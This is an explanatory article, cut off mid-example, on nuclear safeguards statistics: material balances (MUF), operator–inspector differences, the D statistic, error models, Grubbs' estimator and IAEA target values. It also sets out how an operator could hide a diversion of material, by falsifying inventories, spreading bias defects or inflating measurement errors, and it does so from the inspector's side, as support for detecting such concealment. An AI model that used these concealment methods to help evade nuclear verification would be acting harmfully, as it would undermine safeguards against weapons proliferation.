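# Operator–inspector difference statistics and the MUF-D test for falsified measurements

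## Why does an inspector measure again what the operator has already measured?

Operator–inspector difference statistics are calculations nuclear inspectors use to check whether a plant's records of its uranium or plutonium are false. The plant's operator measures all of its nuclear material and declares the results. An inspector then independently measures a sample of the same items and compares the two figures for each item. The inspector scales the differences up to the whole plant to get the D statistic. Subtracting D from the gap in the operator's accounts gives MUF-D, an estimate of how much material is missing, whether or not the operator has told the truth.

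The main user of these statistics is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and that inspectors regularly check those accounts by measuring on site. These checks cover only what a state has declared. Baker notes that an earlier version of the system, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

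Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, writes that the operator of a declared plant produces all the figures and inspectors verify them with independent measurements. If they find no significant differences, the material balance is based on the operator's figures. That makes sense because the operator has the fuller set. IAEA (1982), in Volume 3 of the statistical part of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, assumes that the plant measures every item in the balance, while the inspector usually measures only some of them.

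According to the manual, planners should also assume that any false figure is deliberate, even though clerks sometimes make innocent mistakes. An inspection that allowed only for such mistakes would be of little use against someone who cheats.

### The material balance

Operators account for nuclear material much as a shopkeeper accounts for stock. They take a physical inventory, record everything that comes in and goes out, and take another inventory some months later. The gap between what the books predict and what the second stocktaking finds is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

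MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

In the manual's simplest example, a plant starts with 1000 units, receives 500, ships 800 including waste, and ends with 700, so its MUF is zero.

A plant that handles only whole items, such as finished fuel assemblies, should get zero every time, and any other result points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. Plants that process powders and solutions almost never get zero. Every weighing and chemical analysis has a small error, and a year's errors do not cancel exactly. Material also settles in pipes and ducts, and some leaves in unmeasured waste. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that operators dismantling an old fuel plant at Dounreay in Scotland found 2.29 kg of highly enriched uranium, some of it trapped in ventilation ducts.

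The gaps can be large. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, publishes them by site. For Sellafield, which reprocessed spent fuel, *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* lists an apparent loss of 38.172 kg of plutonium. The 2022/23 report lists an apparent loss of 25.2 kg, and the 2024/25 report lists an apparent gain of 1.121 kg. (British tables put a minus sign before a loss, whereas in the IAEA's convention a loss makes MUF positive.) ONR says the major source of such differences is the uncertainty of many separate measurements.

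Apparent gains are evidence, beyond a regulator's assurance, that a plutonium balance can be off without theft. A minister's list of past balances in Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, includes an apparent gain of 9.1 kg for 1984–85. Nobody smuggles plutonium into a reprocessing plant, so a gain of that size almost certainly comes from measurement and bookkeeping errors, or from old deposits coming loose.

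These amounts are small compared with the whole stock. ONR's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium* list 137.5 tonnes in British product stores at reprocessing plants, of which 38 kg is about 0.03 percent. This comparison makes the instruments look more accurate than they are, because only the material that moved adds new error. An item that sits untouched through the whole period can enter both inventories with the same value, as Croft and Burr (2021) explain in *Essential Statistical Concepts*, and its error then cancels.

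The Sellafield gap of 38 kg of plutonium in 2016/17 was nearly five times the "significant quantity" of 8 kg. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacture. Inspectors plan their work around a goal amount, the missing quantity that an inspection ought to detect, and 8 kg is the natural choice for plutonium.

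To look for a goal amount, inspectors first sort the plant's contents into strata. A stratum is a group of similar items whose declared values come from the same accounting method, such as all the drums of one uranium oxide powder. Because the drums are alike, measuring a few of them is informative about the rest.

### Two ways to hide a removal

Suppose someone at the manual's example plant takes 100 units. The operator can leave the loss in the accounts and hope it passes for measurement error. The IAEA glossary calls this diversion into MUF. Or the operator can declare more material than is there, so that the books still balance, which the glossary calls diversion into D. The operator can also combine the two. In every row below, the plant actually starts with 1000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, and the instruments are perfect.

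| What the operator does | Really there at the end | Booked shipments | Booked ending inventory | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 700 | 800 | 700 | 0 |
| Removes 100 and books the true remainder | 600 | 800 | 600 | 100 |
| Removes 100 and overstates the ending inventory | 600 | 800 | 700 | 0 |
| Removes 100 and conceals half of it | 600 | 820 | 630 | 50 |

The honest plant and the plant that overstates its ending inventory have identical books. An auditor could add up every column again and trace every entry to its source document without finding anything wrong. But some of the second plant's drums hold less than their labels state, and the only way to learn that is to measure them. The operator may not even have to forge an entry, because the ledger also becomes false if someone takes powder out of a drum after its weight has been recorded.

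An operator can also falsify the opening inventory. If it contains 1000 units and the operator records 900, the other 100 can be removed later without the balance showing a loss. Overstating shipments is riskier, since the receiving plant may measure what arrives and record a smaller amount.

An operator who diverts material can leave the loss in MUF without falsifying any data. This works best where the accounts already have large measurement uncertainty. According to the IAEA glossary, the chance of detection is low where measurements are poor or where very large quantities pass through the plant.

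### Random and systematic error

The noise in the accounts depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Suppose a baker weighs 100 bags of flour on a kitchen scale with a flickering display, so that each reading is off by about 2 g, sometimes high and sometimes low. This is random error. Over 100 bags the highs and lows largely cancel, and the total is typically off by about 20 g, not 200 g.

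Now suppose that the scale was also badly zeroed, so it adds 5 g to every reading. These systematic errors don't cancel, and the total is 500 g too high. Weighing the bags again on the same scale will not help, because the second total will also be 500 g too high. Croft and Burr explain the distinction by imagining an endless series of measurements of the same thing. Random error is the difference between a single reading and the average of the series, and systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value.

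According to the IAEA manual, random error can be controlled if there are resources for enough measurements. Systematic error matters more in many safeguards applications because more measurements do not reduce it. An inspector who uses a different instrument at least avoids the faults of the operator's scale. But the inspector's instrument has its own faults, so two honest parties who measure the same drum will still get slightly different results.

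### Tests of significance

Inspectors therefore need a rule for deciding when a gap is too big to attribute to error. They compare it with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter. For one of the manual's example plants, which makes fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, the standard deviation of MUF is about 3.3 kg of plutonium. If nothing is missing, roughly two balances in three will fall within 3.3 kg of zero.

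A significance test starts from the assumption that nothing is missing. The inspector fixes a threshold in advance and rejects the assumption if the result lies beyond it. With a lower threshold, the inspector detects more thefts but also suspects more honest operators. The false alarm probability is the chance that the test indicates a loss at a plant where nothing is missing, and the IAEA glossary gives 1 percent as a typical choice. For the mixed-oxide plant, that choice puts the threshold at about 7.6 kg in a test for losses only.

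The detection probability is the chance that the test raises an alarm when a stated amount is missing. If someone takes 8 kg from the mixed-oxide plant and doesn't falsify the accounts to hide the loss, MUF will scatter around 8 kg instead of zero and will exceed the threshold about 55 percent of the time.

But if the operator takes the same 8 kg and overstates the ending inventory to match, MUF scatters around zero again. The detection probability drops to 1 percent, the false alarm rate. Better instruments would not raise it, because the theft no longer affects the balance. This is the clearest reason to measure the drums a second time. It is also why, as Avenhaus points out, the division of labour implies two tests, one on the differences between operator and inspector and one on the balance itself.

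Neither a pass nor an alarm is conclusive. Croft and Burr describe a common rule that a gap gives no compelling reason to investigate if it is within three standard deviations of zero and within the plant's licence limits. They add that such a gap does not rule out a loss. An alarm may have an innocent explanation. In 2024/25 the uranium company Urenco had an apparent loss at its Capenhurst site in England that exceeded the expected measurement accuracy. According to ONR, an investigation traced it to factors in the plant's operations and accounted for all the qualifying material.

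Regulators also look at how a plant arrives at its figures. ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 53950* (2026) describes a visit in which inspectors sought evidence that the declared MUF of a reprocessing area was based on suitable statistical evaluation and could be traced to accurate records. They rated the result green.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

An operator who falsifies declarations has to decide how to spread the shortfall across items. Inspectors call an item that holds less than its declared amount a defect, and they distinguish defects by size. For example, suppose somebody wants to take 8 kg of plutonium from a store of cans that should each contain 2 kg.

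- **Gross defect:** all or most of the material in an item is gone. Emptying four cans yields the 8 kg.
- **Partial defect:** some fraction of the declared material is missing and the rest is still there. Taking half the contents of eight cans yields the same amount.
- **Bias defect:** only a small fraction is missing. Taking 40 g, or 2 percent, from each of 200 cans also yields 8 kg.

An empty can is easy to recognise. The IAEA manual, which speaks of large, medium and small defects, mentions tipping a container to feel whether it weighs about what it should. But the inspector has to happen to pick one of the four empty cans from among all the others. A bias defect, such as a 2 percent shortfall in every can in the store, is present in any can the inspector picks, but tipping the can won't reveal it, and even a good instrument may not distinguish a shortfall of 40 g from its own error. A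 small shortfall in every can also looks much like the error from a badly zeroed scale. One of the manual's hypothetical diverters relies on this, and understates both the opening and the closing inventory so that a discrepancy could pass for a measurement bias.

### Where the method comes from

The statistics were developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely by J. L. Jaech of the American company Exxon Nuclear and Rudolf Avenhaus of the Bundeswehr university in Munich, both of whom the IAEA thanks at the front of the 1982 manual. Jaech's paper on verifying inventories, written for an IAEA working group that met in Vienna in 1972, already contained the manual's key result on the uncertainty of MUF-D, in different notation. Avenhaus and colleagues treated inspection as a game in which an inspector and a diverter each choose the best strategy against the other. Avenhaus published a book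 on material accountability in 1978, and in 1979 he and H. Frick presented an analysis of what they called the MUF-D evaluation problem at a symposium in Brussels.

The IAEA published the first volume of its statistical instructions in 1977. By the agency's own account, the first two volumes read somewhat like a cookbook, giving steps with little explanation of why they worked. Volume 3, printed in March 1982, replaced the steps with equations and the reasoning behind them. It uses both game theory and other methods, and reports that they generally agree closely on how to plan an inspection.

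## How large are honest measurement errors, and how does an inspector learn their size?

Suppose an operator declares 20.0 kg of uranium in a drum and the inspector measures 19.8 kg. This 200 g difference is normal if two honest measurements of such a drum typically differ by 250 g, but if they typically differ by 30 g, the declaration is almost certainly wrong. Every test in an inspection divides a difference by its expected error, so an inspector with the wrong error figure can reach wrong conclusions from good measurements.

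According to the IAEA manual, weighing a drum, taking a small sample of its powder and analysing the sample for uranium content each add an error to the drum's measurement. The inspector needs to know how large the combined error is and how much of it is common to all the drums.

### Additive and multiplicative errors

The simplest model adds two errors to the true value:

measured value = true value + systematic error + random error

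The operator and the inspector each have their own errors. For drum j in inspection period i:

Operator: Oᵢⱼ = μᵢⱼ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Inspector: Iᵢⱼ = μᵢⱼ + bᵢ + fᵢⱼ

Here μ is the true content, a and b are the systematic errors, and e and f are the random errors. The random errors have both subscripts because they change from drum to drum. The systematic errors have only the period subscript because all drums measured in a period share them. At the next inspection a and b take new values, because someone may have recalibrated the instruments or sent the samples to another laboratory. The IAEA calls a and b short-term systematic errors, to distinguish them from a bias that lasts through every period.

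Whether an error counts as systematic depends on the set of data. If one laboratory analyses three fuel pellets in a single session, its error that day is the same for all three. If the data also include three pellets from a second laboratory, only half of the results share that error.

The additive model suits a scale that reads 5 g too high whatever is on it. Other instruments err in proportion to what they measure. A detector that reads 2 percent high adds 400 g to a 20 kg drum but only 200 g to a 10 kg drum. For such instruments, Burr and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations*, use a multiplicative model, in which the errors are fractions of the true value:

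Operator: Oᵢⱼ = μᵢⱼ (1 + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ)

Inspector: Iᵢⱼ = μᵢⱼ (1 + bᵢ + fᵢⱼ)

The choice between an additive and a multiplicative model matters most when the items differ widely in content. In one example, the true values scatter by 50 percent and the average error variance is the same under both models, but the multiplicative model gives a 15 percent larger standard deviation for the scaled-up difference between operator and inspector. Taking logarithms turns a multiplicative model into an additive one, but the approximation is good only for small errors, with a standard deviation of about 8 percent or less.

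### Measuring a known standard

The most direct way to learn an instrument's error is to measure something whose content is already known. In one of the IAEA manual's examples, a laboratory analyses a plutonium standard twelve times. The standard has an assigned value of 22.12 percent plutonium, and the results average 22.093 percent. Their standard deviation of 0.039 estimates the random error, and the difference of 0.027 between their average and the assigned value estimates the systematic error.

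The manual's calculation supports leaving later results uncorrected. The assigned value has a standard deviation of 0.04, so adding 0.027 to every result would introduce an uncertainty larger than the error the correction was meant to remove.

Measurement conditions also drift. Another example has 17 measurements of a uranium standard, spread over four periods. An analyst who ignores the periods and corrects for the average bias would put the remaining systematic error at about 0.006 percentage points of uranium-235. Allowing for shifts between periods raises the figure to about 0.011. Rounding can also make a scale appear to have no random error. A scale that rounds to the nearest 10 g may show the same weight every time, although rounding alone contributes a standard deviation of about 3 g.

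To estimate random errors, the IAEA prefers measurements on production items to measurements on standards, because a standard is pure and uniform, while a drum of powder may contain impurities or vary from top to bottom. But during an inspection the operator and the inspector usually measure each drum only once, so neither has repeat measurements to compare.

### Grubbs' estimator

In 1948 the statistician Frank Grubbs published a way to estimate both parties' errors when each has measured the same items only once. It uses the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the covariance (a measure of how much two sets of figures rise and fall together).

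Take the additive model and a single inspection period. The systematic errors shift all of a party's figures by the same amount, so they have no effect on the variance. The operator's figures then differ from drum to drum for two reasons: the drums hold different amounts, and the random errors differ. These two causes are unrelated, so their variances add. The same is true of the inspector:

var(O) = var(μ) + var(e)

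var(I) = var(μ) + var(f)

The parties' random errors are also unrelated to each other. Only the true contents make the two sets of figures rise and fall together:

cov(O, I) = var(μ)

So the covariance estimates the real variation between drums, and whatever is left of each party's variance is random error:

var(e) = var(O) − cov(O, I)

var(f) = var(I) − cov(O, I)

Here are invented figures for five drums, in kilograms:

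| Drum | Operator | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 20.6 |

The operator's variance is 0.100, the inspector's is 0.145, and the covariance is 0.095. Subtracting the covariance from each variance gives a random error variance of 0.005 for the operator and 0.050 for the inspector, or standard deviations of about 0.07 kg and 0.22 kg. The inspector's figures average 0.1 kg higher than the operator's, but this offset does not affect these estimates.

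Estimating the systematic errors requires data from several inspection periods. If a party's average moves from one period to the next by more than the scatter between drums would produce, the excess is an estimate of systematic error. The multiplicative model makes this harder because a systematic error also scales the differences between full and half-full drums. Burr and colleagues therefore solve two equations together, one for the scatter within periods and one for the scatter between them.

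With so few drums, one reading can change the estimates a lot. If the inspector had read 20.8 kg instead of 20.6 kg on the fifth drum, the covariance would be 0.115, which is more than the operator's total variance of 0.100. The estimate of the operator's error variance would then be −0.015, and a variance cannot be negative.

Real data produce impossible results too. Burr and colleagues plot measurements of drums of uranium dioxide (UO2) powder, four drums in each of three inspection periods. In the first and third periods, the drums with higher operator values tended to have lower inspector values, so the covariance was negative, and so was the estimated variance of the true contents. The estimator then also exaggerates both parties' errors, because subtracting a negative covariance increases the error estimates. A negative covariance can easily occur by chance when there are only four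 drums and they are nearly alike.

In a similar case, the IAEA manual replaces a negative estimate of error variance with zero. Taken literally, a zero means the party's instrument is perfect. An inspector who used the zero in a test would set the tolerance too low and accuse honest operators too often.

Error variances are easier to estimate with a third measurement method. When two methods measure the same item, the true value cancels from the difference between them, and the variance of that difference is the sum of the two error variances. Three methods give three such sums, which can be solved for the three error variances. In one of the manual's examples, three laboratories analyse uranium in metal turnings. The variances of the differences are 43.7 for laboratories 1 and 2, 12.5 for laboratories 1 and 3, and 35.8 for laboratories 2 and 3. The error variance of laboratory 1 is then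 (43.7 + 12.5 − 35.8) / 2 = 10.2, a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. The standard deviations for laboratories 2 and 3 are 5.8 and 1.5 percentage points.

With only two parties, an inspector can still reliably estimate the sum of their error variances. In the five-drum example, the variance of the differences is 0.055, which is 0.005 plus 0.050. A variance calculated directly from the differences can never be negative. Burr and colleagues do the same with relative differences and find that it works well however much the items vary. The sum is enough for testing differences between the two parties, but not for testing MUF, which contains only the operator's errors.

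### Errors in the error estimate

An estimated variance can be badly wrong even when it is positive. If the errors are normally distributed, the relative standard deviation of an estimated variance is √(2/k), where k is the number of measurements minus one. For five drums this is 71 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 201 drums.

Burr and colleagues simulated how this uncertainty affects an inspection plan for a store of 200 items. The inspector's instrument has a random error of 5 percent and a systematic error of 0.5 percent, and the operator's errors are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The inspector wants a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, with a false alarm probability of 5 percent. An inspector who knew the true sizes of the errors would calculate that measuring 22 items is enough. The simulated inspector has to estimate them from earlier paired measurements,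 and the researchers repeated the calculation at least 100,000 times with newly simulated errors.

With four earlier pairs, two from each of two periods, the calculated sample size was typically wrong by 12.9 items. An inspector with so few pairs might measure nine or ten items and have much less chance of detecting the loss than planned, or measure 35 and waste days of work. With more data, the typical error fell to between 6.3 and 8.0 items.

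The improvement is modest for the largest data set, which had 500 pairs, probably in part because the pairs came from only five inspection periods and each period gives just one example of the systematic error. Burr and colleagues consider 100 pairs per period unrealistic, but they think ten pairs in each of three to five periods is usually possible with reasonable resources. The results also depend on the shape of the error distribution, and the uncertainty grew when they replaced the normal distribution with another.

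### International target values

A single plant produces few pairs of operator and inspector measurements, but the IAEA has collected them from plants around the world for more than 30 years. Its analysts use them to estimate random and systematic errors for each method and material, and outside experts review the results. The agency publishes the agreed figures as target values, the errors that a typical plant laboratory or an inspector should be able to achieve on one measurement under normal conditions.

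European laboratories drew up the first such list in 1979, and the IAEA issued its own in 1993. Its latest full edition is *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). The agency used to revise the values about every ten years, but *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes a new process that allows updates at any time.

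The values below are standard deviations, as a percentage of the measured quantity.

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing on a platform scale | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Taking a sample of uranium oxide powder | 0.2 | not set | – |
| Taking a sample of dirty uranium scrap | 10 | not set | – |
| Uranium content of a pure compound, by titration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
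| Plutonium content of oxide or nitrate, by titration | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Plutonium content of dissolved spent fuel, by X-ray instrument | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Plutonium content of dilute waste, by alpha spectrometry | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium, by mass spectrometer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Enrichment of low-enriched oxide through 1.5 mm of steel, by simple gamma detector | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

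Honest measurement errors vary widely in size with the method and the material. A laboratory can determine enrichment about 25 times more accurately than an inspector who holds a simple detector against the container, but the laboratory needs a sample. With dirty scrap, the accuracy of the analysis hardly matters, because a spoonful from one part of the container may differ by 10 percent from the rest.

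### Error budgets and Bayesian estimates

Laboratories usually calculate their errors from the bottom up. They write the result as a formula, estimate the uncertainty of each input, and combine these uncertainties into an error budget. The international rules for doing so are in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM).

The table's values can be used to estimate the measurement error for a drum of uranium oxide powder. The uranium content is the weight multiplied by the measured concentration, so the relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The random error is √(0.05² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.23 percent. The systematic error, leaving out sampling because it has no systematic target value, is √(0.05² + 0.1²), or 0.11 percent. For 20 kg of uranium, these are about 46 g and 22 g.

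The random error is twice the systematic error on one drum, but the systematic error is larger for a whole store. If the operator weighs, samples and analyses 100 drums separately, the random errors total about 460 g and the systematic errors 2.2 kg.

This is why the IAEA publishes two figures for each method. When experts met to revise the target values in 2010, some objected that GUM gives a laboratory a single total uncertainty. The agency's evaluators answered that they add up many measurements, and to do so correctly they need to know which part of the error the measurements share. Laboratories and evaluators later addressed the disagreement in a joint paper, *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis*. The IAEA reports that they found the two approaches complementary and mathematically equivalent.

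Each approach can be used to check the other. A budget includes only the sources of error that somebody thought of, but paired measurements include every error that occurred, so if the pairs scatter more than the budget predicts, the budget is missing something. Paired data alone do not show where an error comes from, and they cannot help with an instrument that inspectors have not yet used in the field.

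To make a Bayesian estimate, the inspector starts with a range of plausible error sizes, perhaps from similar plants, and adjusts it as new pairs come in. The range contains no negative variances, so the estimate cannot be negative. Burr and colleagues mention that a Bayesian alternative to Grubbs' estimator was under investigation.

In one simple version, the inspector treats earlier knowledge as if it came from a certain number of measurements. Suppose experience suggests an error of 5 percent, and the inspector gives this the weight of 20 measurements. Five new pairs suggest 8 percent, but they count as only four because their average must also be estimated from them. The combined estimate is √((20 × 5² + 4 × 8²) / 24), or 5.6 percent. This weighting keeps the inspector from overreacting to a handful of drums, but it also makes the estimate slow to reflect a real deterioration in the instrument.

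### Can an operator gain by exaggerating the errors?

The operator supplies one of the two measurements in every pair, and an operator who plans to remove material has a reason to make the errors look large. Larger expected errors widen the tolerance, and according to the IAEA glossary, poor measurements can hide both false declarations and losses left in MUF.

An operator who exaggerates measurement error on paper is fairly easy to expose. If the operator claims an error of 0.5 percent and the paired measurements show about 0.1 percent, the claim needs explaining. The IAEA manual advises inspectors not to accept a plant's calculated error for MUF on trust. They can compare it with experience at similar plants, investigate a large discrepancy, and correct the figure if it is wrong. They can also watch the operator's staff at work, have them measure standards that the IAEA provides, and take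 samples for their own laboratories.

Real errors are harder to deal with. If the operator measures carelessly on purpose, Grubbs' estimator will correctly give a large error, and the tolerance will widen. False declarations can also widen the tolerance. In the five-drum example, the differences between operator and inspector had a standard deviation of 0.23 kg. Suppose the operator of a large store of such drums overstates half of them, chosen at random, by 0.5 kg each. Each overstatement is less than three standard deviations, so few drums would stand out. But the falsification adds 0.0625 kg² to the variance of the differences, which raises their standard deviation to 0.34 kg. If the inspector took that for honest error and used it at the next inspection, the tolerance would be almost 50% wider.

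An inspector therefore needs a benchmark for measurement error that the operator cannot influence. The target values serve this purpose fairly well because they draw on data from many plants, so no single operator can affect them much. They are goals, not legal requirements, but safeguards agreements do require plants' measurements to meet the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality.

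In the 1970s the IAEA also set standards for the material balance as a whole. These standards of accountancy give the expected error in closing a balance at each type of plant, such as 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication. The IAEA wrote in 2022 that it had never revised them and that they could still serve as overall limits. If an evaluator uses the standard in the test whenever the operator's calculated error is larger, the operator gains nothing by exaggerating the error beyond the standard.

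The limit raises the false alarm probability for honest operators with poor instruments. If a plant's true error is twice the standard, and the evaluator uses the standard to set the threshold for a 1 percent false alarm probability, the real probability is about 12 percent. That puts pressure on the operator to improve the plant's measurements, but it also means more investigations that find no theft.

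The 0.3 percent limit from the 1970s is loose for a modern plant. Suppose uranium enters and leaves a plant through separate scales and laboratories, each with the 0.11 percent systematic error from the drum budget. Leaving aside the inventories and the random errors, which largely cancel over thousands of drums, the error of the balance is about 0.16 percent of the material that passes through. The operator could claim nearly twice that before reaching the limit, so the limit would stop only gross exaggeration. To catch anything smaller, inspectors have to rely on the target values, comparisons with similar plants and their own checks of the operator's measurements.

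## What is the D statistic, and how is it calculated?

Inspectors can use target values and earlier paired measurements to estimate how far two honest measurements of one drum are likely to differ. To check a whole plant, they need the same comparison for thousands of drums, most of which they have not measured. So they average the differences in their sample and scale the average up to all the drums.

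For a stratum of N items, of which the inspector measures n:

D = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value) over the n items

In the five-drum example used for Grubbs' estimator, the operator's figures are on average 0.1 kg lower than the inspector's. If those five drums are a random sample from a stratum of 100, D is 100 × (−0.1), or −10 kg. The operator's total for the stratum is then about 10 kg lower than the inspector's would have been if the inspector had measured every drum.

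### Adding up the strata

An understated delivery and an understated ending inventory have opposite effects on the material balance. Inspectors therefore combine the strata with the signs used in MUF:

D for the plant = D of beginning inventory + D of receipts − D of shipments − D of ending inventory

With these signs, every falsification that hides a loss makes D negative. *INSPECT*, a paper from Pacific Northwest Laboratory on computer programs for planning inspections, lists the diverter's options for receipts, shipments and ending inventory. The table adds beginning inventory.

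| Where the false figure is | What hides a loss | Operator − inspector | Sign in D | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | Understating it | Negative | + | Negative |
| Receipts | Understating them | Negative | + | Negative |
| Shipments | Overstating them | Positive | − | Negative |
| Ending inventory | Overstating it | Positive | − | Negative |

Suppose a plant operator removes 100 units and conceals half of the loss by recording 820 units of shipments instead of 800 and 630 units of ending inventory instead of 600. If an inspector measured everything with perfect instruments, D would be −20 − 30 = −50, the negative of the concealed amount.

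Concealment moves D in only one direction, so inspectors use a one-sided test and raise an alarm only if D is far enough below zero. For a false alarm probability of 5 percent, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below zero. A two-sided test would need 1.960, because half of its false alarms would come from positive values, which do not suggest a hidden loss. The IAEA manual still advises inspectors to tell the plant about a large difference in the harmless direction, since it suggests a measurement system is faulty.

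Whether a positive or negative D is suspicious for a single stratum depends on where the stratum stands in the balance. Burr and colleagues use the single-stratum formula without the plant-wide signs, and their test gives an alarm when D is more than about three standard deviations above zero. A positive D is the suspicious direction for a store whose operator might declare more than the store holds.

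### The variance of D

Whether −10 kg is a lot depends on the standard deviation of D. In the additive error model, with systematic errors a and b and random errors e and f, the difference for one drum is:

(μ + a + e) − (μ + b + f) = (a − b) + (e − f)

The true content cancels, so it doesn't matter whether the sample happens to include the fuller drums. The systematic part, a − b, is the same for every drum in the stratum, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The random part, e − f, is different for each drum, and averaging over n drums divides its variance by n. Scaling up by N multiplies the variance by N²:

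variance of D = N² × (σ_R² / n + σ_S²)

Here σ_R² is the sum of the two parties' random error variances, and σ_S² is the sum of their systematic error variances.

In the five-drum example, σ_R² is 0.055 kg². Suppose each party also has a systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.05 kg, so σ_S² is 0.005 kg². With five of the 100 drums sampled, D has a standard deviation of 12.6 kg, so a D of −10 kg is unremarkable. Sampling 20 drums would reduce the standard deviation to 8.8 kg. Measuring all 100 would reduce it only to 7.4 kg, because the systematic errors alone contribute 7.1 kg.

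Even after measuring every drum, an inspector still has uncertainty from both the operator's and the inspector's measurement errors. In an ordinary survey of a finite population without measurement error, as Burr and colleagues point out, no uncertainty remains after every member has been examined.

The manual gives an example with 22 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment. The shipper and the receiver each have a value for every cylinder, and their values are compared in the same way as an operator's and an inspector's. The shipper's values add up to 2,116 pounds of uranium-235, 3.48 pounds less than the receiver's. The standard deviation of this difference is 3.82 pounds, even though nobody had to extrapolate from a sample. Almost all of the variance comes from errors that several cylinders share, and less than half a percent comes from random weighing errors,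 which are separate for each cylinder.

### When errors grow with the content

For the multiplicative error model, Burr and colleagues give a longer formula, in which δ_R and δ_S are the combined random and systematic errors as fractions of the content:

variance of D = (N / n) × δ_R² × Σμ² + T² × δ_S² + ((N − n) / n) × N × σ_μ² × δ_S²

Σμ² is the sum of the squared contents of all N items, T is the total content of the stratum, and σ_μ² is the variance of the contents from item to item. The first two terms correspond to the random and systematic parts of the additive formula. The third arises because the sampled items may be fuller or emptier than average. If an instrument reads 2 percent high and the sample happens to consist of full drums, scaling up the differences overstates the stratum's error. The third term is zero if all the drums have the same content or if the inspector measures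 all of them.

In one comparison of the two models, the items vary widely around an average of 100 units, with a random error of 10 percent and a systematic error of 2 percent. The standard deviation of D is 270.8 under the additive model and 310.2 under the multiplicative model.

The IAEA acknowledged this mismatch in its 1982 manual. D uses differences, which suit errors of constant size, but the agency generally assumes that errors are proportional to content. Ratios of the two parties' measurements would fit that assumption better, but the agency judged that replacing a familiar statistic would cause more trouble than it was worth. It multiplies percentage errors by the amount of material in each stratum, and notes that this is strictly correct only if the inspected items contain as much material on average as the rest. Burr and colleagues also mention a test based on relative differences,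 which would not require an estimate of how much the contents vary.

### Square then add, or add then square

A plant has many strata, scales and laboratories, and an error in one instrument can affect several strata at once. The manual's rule is to square random errors and then add them, but to add systematic errors and then square the sum.

The manual illustrates this with 19 cylinders that a plant weighs over four days: four on the first day, three on the second, seven on the third and five on the fourth. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.6 pounds. A further error of 1.2 pounds changes from day to day but is the same for all the cylinders weighed on one day. The scale also has a constant error of 0.6 pounds. The variance of the total weight has three parts:

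- **Random error:** 19 × 1.6² = 48.6
- **Daily error:** (4² + 3² + 7² + 5²) × 1.2² = 142.6
- **Constant error:** 19² × 0.6² = 130.0

The constant error is the smallest error on any one cylinder, but it contributes more than twice as much as the random error to the variance of the total. The daily error is a short-term systematic error, constant within each day and random from one day to the next.

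For D, the amounts also carry plus and minus signs, so a systematic error can cancel between strata. The manual's second example plant makes fuel from low-enriched uranium. It receives 240,000 kg of uranium, ships 238,800 kg as product and discards 1,200 kg in waste. The inspector weighs the receipts and the product on the same scale, which has a long-term systematic error of 0.0439 percent. This produces an error of about 105 kg on the receipts and nearly the same error, with the opposite sign, on the product. The two mostly cancel, leaving an error of about half a kilogram, which is 0.0439 percent of the net 1,200 kg. If the inspector instead weighed receipts and product on separate scales with independent errors of this size, the combined error would be about 149 kg.

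Laboratory errors on receipts and product do not cancel in this way, because the two materials need different analytical methods. Sending the samples to several laboratories reduces these errors. In the manual's example, two laboratories analyse samples of the received powder, and each laboratory's samples represent 120,000 kg. The between-laboratory error for this method is 0.0544 percent, so with a single laboratory the variance would be (0.000544 × 240,000)², or 17,046 kg². With two, it is 2 × (0.000544 × 120,000)², or 8,523 kg², because one laboratory may read high while the other reads low. Three laboratories share the product samples, which reduces that part of the variance from 15,539 to 5,180 kg².

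Dividing the work among four laboratories also adds a little variance, about 1,513 kg². At a single laboratory, errors on the opening and closing inventories would cancel, since both contain 11,200 kg of the same kinds of material. They no longer cancel completely when the samples are spread unevenly over four laboratories. The total between-laboratory variance still falls from 32,584 to 15,215 kg². The other errors are unaffected, so the standard deviation of D falls only from about 321 to 293 kg.

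Calculating all this by hand is laborious. The *INSPECT* programs need a description of every stratum and separate error figures for weighing, sampling, analysis and differences between laboratories. Pacific Northwest Laboratory first ran them on a minicomputer and later converted them for the IBM machine at IAEA headquarters.

### A complete test

The manual's Example 5.13(a) concerns plutonium oxide powder that the mixed-oxide plant receives. The stratum has 24 batches, with 768 containers and 1,536 kg of plutonium in total, or about 2 kg per container.

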